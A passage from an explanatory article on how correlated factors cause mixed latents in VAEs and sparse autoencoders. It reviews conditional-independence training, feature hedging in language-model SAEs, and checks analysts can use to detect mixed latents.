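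The paper gives the variance of the noise as 0.01, but its results match a variance of 0.1. The difference matters. With a noise variance of 0.01, ordinary regression would give the other measurement a weight of only 0.02. It would explain 99.0% of the variance in training and 98.9% without the correlation, so there would be almost no problem to solve. (The paper also prints a weight of 1 for the conditionally independent solution. That would explain 90.0%, and the reported 90.9% requires the slightly smaller weight in the table.)

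Labels are therefore enough in this example when the measurements are precise, but when they are noisy, training must also discourage the model from using the correlation.

### Making latents independent within groups

For images, the researchers enforce conditional independence by swapping latents between examples. In the earlier population of bananas and strawberries, the procedure would be:

1. Divide the latents into a group for shape and a group for colour, and train a linear classifier to predict each property from its own group.
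2. Select all the bananas in a batch.
3. Keep each banana's shape latents, but replace its colour latents with those of another banana.
4. Train a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish these recombined codes from real ones, and train the encoder to make them indistinguishable.
5. Do the same for strawberries, and then for yellow fruit and red fruit, swapping the shape latents within each colour.

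A code that separates shape from colour passes this test. All bananas have the same shape latents, so swapping their colour latents produces only codes that already occur, at the same frequency as before. If the shape latents also encoded colour, some recombined codes would pair shape latents that encode yellow with colour latents that encode red, and the discriminator could detect them.

If latents were instead swapped among all the fruit, a code that kept shape and colour separate would produce red bananas five times as often as they really occur, and the discriminator would detect the excess. The encoder could prevent this only by losing information about shape or colour, or by mixing the two.

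The researchers tested the method on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. They selected images so that the labels "male" and "smiling" had a correlation of 0.8, which meant that most of the men smiled and most of the women did not. The table gives the percentage of wrong predictions for each group:

| Training | Non-smiling women (common) | Smiling men (common) | Smiling women (rare) | Non-smiling men (rare) |
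|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 4% | 5% | 33% | 49% |
| Labels and independence | 24% | 28% | 11% | 26% |
| Labels and conditional independence | 9% | 9% | 19% | 25% |

Conditional independence reduced the error rate on non-smiling men from 49% to 25%, but roughly doubled it on the two common groups. If both labels are evenly split, the common groups make up 90% of the faces at this correlation, and the average error rises from 8.2% to 10.3%. If all four groups were equally common, the average error would fall from 22.8% to 15.5%. Whether the method is worthwhile therefore depends on how likely the correlation is to change and how much errors on the rare groups matter.

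Conditional independence also produced less entangled latents. On CelebA images without the correlation, the DCI disentanglement score was 0.46 with labels only, 0.60 with independence and 0.81 with conditional independence. The BetaVAE score was 1.0 for all three, so it again failed to detect the entanglement. Under changed correlations, conditional independence kept its advantage when the researchers used fewer labels, down to 513 per attribute, or 5% of the full set.

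These encoders were small networks without a decoder, not VAEs. The researchers avoided VAEs because the ELBO encourages all latents to be independent, which conflicts with conditional independence. The experiments therefore show that labels can help an encoder separate correlated attributes, but not that adding the same penalty to a VAE would work. The swapping procedure also needs attributes with distinct values, and it takes more computation as the number of values grows. Someone also has to decide in advance which correlations the model should ignore.

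### A version without labels for reinforcement learning

*Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Dunion, McInroe and colleagues, 2023) adapted this approach to programs that learn by trial and error to control simulated objects from images. These programs have no labels for the true factors, so the method instead makes each latent independent of the others given its own previous value and the program's previous action. In theory, this requires the whole history of the latent and the actions, but using only the previous step worked better in practice because longer histories slowed learning.

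Dunion and colleagues tested their method on tasks that each had two versions of an object, which differed in shape and needed different control. During training, one version was blue 95% of the time and the other was green 95% of the time. They then removed or reversed this correlation. Before any further training, their method scored on average 77% higher across four tasks than the same learning algorithm without it. When they reversed the colours in a task that involves balancing a pole on a cart, the average score was 746 with the method and 233 without it. On the same task, the method also beat a version that used the true factors as labels. Its advantage shrank when the training correlation reached 0.99, and it increased running time by 67%. Their evidence of disentanglement includes maps of the pixels that influence each latent, in which some latents focus on the length of the pole.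 These encoders aren't VAEs either, and the main evidence that they separate the factors is indirect, because it comes from how well the programs perform when the colours change.

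## What correlation means for reading a latent as a feature

An analyst usually works out what a latent stands for from its traversal. Take a VAE that has learned the sum-and-difference code at a correlation of 0.8. As an invented example, let the average person be 170 cm tall with 25 cm feet, with standard deviations of 10 cm and 1.5 cm. The latent traversals then run as follows:

| Latent | At −2 | At 0 | At +2 |
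|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 151 cm tall, 22.2 cm feet | 170 cm tall, 25 cm feet | 189 cm tall, 27.8 cm feet |
| Difference | 164 cm tall, 25.9 cm feet | 170 cm tall, 25 cm feet | 176 cm tall, 24.1 cm feet |

The sum latent looks like a single concept. Traversing it turns small people into large people, and every image on the way is plausible because the path stays within combinations common in the training data. The difference latent barely changes the person, so an analyst may well dismiss it as a minor detail.

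### Naming, editing and removing

Suppose the analyst mostly notices people getting taller and names the sum latent "height". The name works quite well in the training population, where the latent explains 90% of the variance in height. But if someone of average height, 170 cm, has 28 cm feet, an analyst who converts their latent into a height will get 180 cm. "Size" would be a better name, but the analyst would choose it only after noticing that feet get longer too.

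Editing goes wrong in a similar way. An analyst who raises the sum latent by 1.05 to make a person 10 cm taller also makes the feet 1.5 cm longer. Changing height alone requires raising the sum latent by 0.53 and the difference latent, which seemed unimportant, by 1.58.

Researchers also test what a program depends on by ablating latents, which means setting a latent to its average value for every input and checking whether the output changes. For example, a program might recommend shoe sizes from the VAE's code, using only foot length. Fixing the sum latent removes 90% of the variance in foot length, so the recommendations become nearly useless. An analyst who has named this latent "height" will wrongly conclude that the program depends on height.

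Removing the "height" latent does not remove all information about height. The difference latent still explains 10% of the variance in height in the training population, and 50% in a population where height and foot length are uncorrelated.

### Is a mixed latent an error?

There is a good case for a latent that encodes the sum of height and foot length. If a code can keep only one number per person, the sum is the best choice. It accounts for 90% of the variance in each property, whereas height alone accounts for all the variance in height but only 64% of the variance in foot length, an average of 82%. With two numbers, a code that mixes the properties still fits the data better under a factorised prior than one that separates them. The sum may also be closer to a real cause. Among children, age drives both height and foot length, and their sum probably follows age more closely than either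 does alone.

Other kinds of network also use correlations in this way. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions have to overlap. They trained autoencoders to compress lists of which of 10,000 common words appear in a Wikipedia passage. Words that often occur together got similar directions, so the presence of "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". The overlap was useful here, although researchers usually treat it as noise that the network has to filter out.

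In one extreme case, the network could hardly reconstruct the word "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input. In real passages, the network explained more than half of the variance in whether the word was present, and the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained it. Overlapping directions for correlated words also need smaller weights than nearly separate directions for every word, so overlap was more common when training penalised large weights. However, Prieto and colleagues note that the overlap fits the signal less well when the correlations in new data differ from those in training.

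Träuble and colleagues want separate latents to help models work on new populations, change one property without changing the others, and make fair decisions.

The two sides mostly have different purposes in mind:

| Purpose | Better code |
|---|---|
| Generating more images like the training data | Mixed |
| Summarising each image in as few numbers as possible | Mixed |
| Measuring one property where the correlation may differ | Separate |
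| Changing one property and leaving the other alone | Separate |
| Making a decision that ignores one property | Separate |

For generation and compression, whether a latent can mix correlated factors depends mainly on whether the correlation still holds where people use the code. For interpretation, separate latents are better even if the correlation in the data never changes, because an analyst who edits or removes a single latent breaks the correlation and creates combinations of factors that the data rarely contain. A mixed latent can therefore describe the data accurately and still mislead an analyst who treats it as a single property.

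### Sparse autoencoders

The same question now arises for language models. A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called activations, which rarely have a clear meaning individually. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates this list as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder computes a value for each of thousands of latents, and most of these values are zero for any one token. Its decoder multiplies each latent's direction by its value and adds up the results. Training reduces the squared error of the reconstruction while limiting how many latents are active. Researchers hope that each latent will match one feature, such as "this text is in French".

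An SAE has no prior that makes its latents independent, so Proposition 1 doesn't apply to it. It can still mix correlated features. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, demonstrated this with an SAE that had only one latent. Its training data contained two features, each of which was either present with strength 1 or absent. The features had perpendicular directions in a space of 50 dimensions, and feature 1 was present in 25% of the examples. The researchers varied how often feature 2 occurred with and without it:

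| Relationship | Feature 2 present, given feature 1 | Feature 2 present, without feature 1 | What the latent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | Feature 1 only |
| Positive correlation | 20% | 10% | Feature 1 plus some of feature 2, unless the sparsity penalty was high |
| Negative correlation | 10% | 20% | Feature 1 minus some of feature 2 |
| Feature 2 requires feature 1 | 20% | 0% | Feature 1 plus about a quarter as much of feature 2 |

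This mixing is called feature hedging. The positive correlation in the table is weak, with a coefficient of 0.13, and deep VAEs had barely begun to mix size and viewing angle at 0.19.

When the researchers gave the SAE two latents, it recovered both features perfectly, whether the correlation was positive or negative. This is good evidence that having too few latents caused the mixing.

### Why squared error rewards hedging

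Chanin and colleagues also calculated the loss for a simple case. Feature 1 occurs alone in 30% of the examples, both features occur in 10%, and neither occurs in the rest. The encoder and decoder use the same direction, which has length 1.

If the latent points exactly along feature 1, it reconstructs that feature perfectly and always misses feature 2. The squared error is 1 whenever both features are present, so the average error is 0.10.

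Suppose the latent is tilted by 17 degrees towards feature 2. When feature 1 occurs alone, the reconstruction wrongly includes a little of feature 2, and the error rises from 0 to 0.08. When both occur, the error falls from 1 to 0.45. The average error is 0.3 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.07, which is 30% lower than before. This angle gives the lowest average error, and the latent contains 0.3 times as much of feature 2 as of feature 1.

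A sparsity penalty doesn't remove the incentive to mix some of feature 2 into the latent here. Feature 2 never occurs without feature 1, so the mixing doesn't make the latent active more often. When the two features are only positively correlated, the mixed latent is also active when feature 2 occurs alone, which explains why a high penalty prevented hedging in that case.

The tilted direction is the first principal component of the activations, calculated without subtracting their mean. So the geometry is much the same as in the linear VAE, but the causes of mixing are different. The VAEs of Träuble and colleagues mixed size and viewing angle even with ten latents for six factors, because a factorised prior favours independent latents. A narrow SAE mixes features because it has no latent for one of them and can reduce its error by representing part of that feature in another latent. Adding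 latents solves the problem in the SAE's toy example, but it wouldn't stop the VAE's prior from favouring mixing.

The two causes can also look alike to an analyst. In the two-pixel example, the VAE with β = 4 dropped its difference latent, and the remaining latent encoded overall size. With either cause, the analyst sees one latent that responds to two properties and may name it after the more obvious one.

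### Evidence from language models

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging indirectly. They trained an SAE, added 64 new latents and continued training. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, that part should disappear from the old latent's direction. They measured how far the old directions had moved along the new ones, and subtracted the movement along 64 random directions. They also continued training a copy without new latents, so that changes from extra training alone wouldn't count as hedging.

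They applied this to two small language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. On Gemma-2-2b, SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer showed much more hedging than wider ones, but the measure didn't reach zero even with 65,536 latents. In a separate test, they added one latent to an SAE with 8,192. The new latent responded to stylesheets in web page code. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an attribute that web pages use to link stylesheets and other files.

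The decline with width and the example both fit the theory. But the comparison with random directions may be too easy a test. Any disturbance from adding latents is likely to move the old ones along directions in which the activations vary a lot, and the new latents probably point along such directions too. So some of the score that remains at large widths may not reflect hedging.

Removal tests haven't settled the matter either. One test trains a classifier on texts in which two properties, such as profession and gender, always go together, then measures how well removing a few latents stops the classifier from using the unwanted property. Another measures whether removing a few latents damages one classifier without affecting others. An SAE with separate latents for each property should score well on both tests. But when Chanin and colleagues varied the settings of a type of SAE that contains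 smaller SAEs, the best settings differed between the tests, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

### Enough latents but too few active

A wide SAE can also mix features if too few of its latents are active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs on synthetic data with five features, of which two were present on average. The SAEs had enough latents for all five features, and one feature was correlated with each of the other four. An SAE that used two latents per example on average learned all the features correctly. Another SAE started from the correct solution but was limited to 1.8 latents on average. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the four features each took on part of the feature correlated with them.

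When two factors were negatively correlated, the latent for one also included a negative component of the other. In a language model, a latent for French poetry could also slightly encode "not Harry Potter", because the two topics rarely occur together.

In a larger test with 50 features, of which 11 were present on average, the SAE could have only five latents active at once. The trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true features under the same limit. As with VAEs on correlated data, a mixed code scored better on the training objective than the correct one. Researchers often compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given number of active latents, and they would also have rejected the correct SAE on that basis.

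Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest checking for mixed latents without labels, by measuring how much the latents' decoder directions overlap. Mixed latents share parts of the same features, so their directions overlap more. In their simulations, the average overlap was lowest when the SAE had the right number of active latents. On Gemma-2-2b, the number chosen this way also gave the best results when single latents had to identify known concepts. They conclude that most SAEs in common use have too few active latents. But some overlap would be correct if language models give related features similar directions, as the autoencoders of Prieto and colleagues did.

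### How serious the problem is

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found a milder effect in a larger simulation. In *SynthSAEBench*, they created data with 16,384 known features and trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on it. As they strengthened the correlations, most SAEs reconstructed the data better, but their latents became slightly worse at detecting individual features. Stronger correlations had mixed effects on how well the latents' directions matched the true ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think that overlapping feature directions and hierarchies, such as "golden retriever" occurring only with "dog", mattered more than the added correlations.

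The added correlations were weak, so this result doesn't show that strong correlations are harmless. According to the procedure that generated them, the typical correlation between two features was about 0.05 in the standard setting and could not rise much above 0.08. The hierarchies, which are a strong form of correlation, covered 10,880 of the features and were present throughout. The mild result therefore mainly concerns what happens when many weak correlations are added to data that already contain strong ones.

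*HiPACE* (2026) reports almost no hedging in an SAE for Pythia-160m, another small language model. It examined latents for 50 families of related words and found a median mismatch of 0.014 between a latent's encoder and decoder directions, on a scale from 0 to 1. However, hedging as Chanin and colleagues define it affects the encoder and decoder equally, so a badly mixed latent could also have a mismatch of zero. The result is better evidence against feature absorption, a different fault in which a general latent stays inactive because a more specific one activates instead.

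Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, studied networks that learn to classify inputs generated from hidden variables. They proved that if only a few variables are active at a time and the network has enough dimensions, its internal representation can determine every variable exactly, however the variables are correlated. But the proof assumes that we know each variable's direction in the representation, so it doesn't guarantee that a sparse autoencoder will find those directions from correlated data.

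Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) address this problem more directly in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. They proved that two SAEs trained on the same data will learn nearly the same latents if both reconstruct the data accurately and meet certain conditions. One condition is that no two latents are always active together. This resembles the full-support condition for VAEs, because correlation is allowed as long as the features sometimes occur apart. The theorem is compatible with hedging because an SAE with too few latents can't reconstruct the data accurately.

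In practice, repeated training runs still learn different latents. When Nelson and colleagues trained standard SAEs on Pythia-160m several times, the sets of active latents for the same token overlapped by only 40% on average. An improved design raised the overlap to 63%. A latent that appears in only one run is a poor candidate for a real feature, but even one that appears in every run can still combine several factors, as when a linear VAE learns the sum of height and foot length every time it is trained.

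### Checks an analyst can run

An analyst who suspects that a latent mixes two properties can test it in three ways. Take a latent named "height", with foot length as the suspected partner. The table uses the invented measurements from the start of this section:

| Check | Separate code | Sum latent | Height latent of the height-and-remainder code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent's value for a 180 cm person with 23.5 cm feet | 1 | 0 | 1 |
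| Change in the latent if feet are 1.5 cm longer and height is the same | 0 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Change in foot length when the latent rises by 1 | 0 | 1.4 cm | 1.2 cm |

**Testing on decorrelated data** can show whether a latent represents height alone. Among people whose feet match their height, the sum latent is almost indistinguishable from a real height latent. For a person of 180 cm with 26.5 cm feet, the sum latent is 1.05 and the height latent is 1. The difference is clear only when the feet don't match, so the test images should contain equal numbers of all four combinations of tall or short people with long or short feet. If the latent is lower for tall people with short feet than for tall people with long feet, it doesn't represent height alone. This check works better on individual latents than on an average score for the whole code, which can hide a pair of latents that mix height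 and foot length.

Such examples are easier to obtain for language models, because an analyst can write them. To test the "rel" latent, for instance, an analyst can write HTML that uses "rel" to link an icon instead of a stylesheet.

If there are too few unusual examples for a balanced test, the analyst can group ordinary ones so that one factor is constant within each group. Among people of the same height, a latent for height should not change with foot length. It should still change with height among people with the same foot length. If it doesn't, it was probably a foot-length latent that only seemed to follow height because of the correlation. Grouping requires labels for both properties, and it becomes unreliable when the correlation is so strong that little variation remains within each group.

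**Traversals from atypical examples.** Both previous checks examine how the encoder responds to people, so the height latent of the height-and-remainder code passes them. Only a traversal reveals that raising this latent also lengthens the feet. The change is easy to miss if the starting image shows an average person, because longer feet look natural on a taller person. If the image shows a tall person with short feet, the analyst can check whether the feet stay short. In a separate code they do, and the person looks increasingly unusual. It also helps to measure height and foot length in the first and last images instead of judging only whether the images look realistic.

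The equivalent for an SAE is to add a latent's direction to the language model's activations and see what else changes. A classifier trained to detect the feature suspected of being correlated with the latent's feature can measure this, provided its training texts contained each feature without the other. Otherwise the classifier may have learned the same mixture as the latent.
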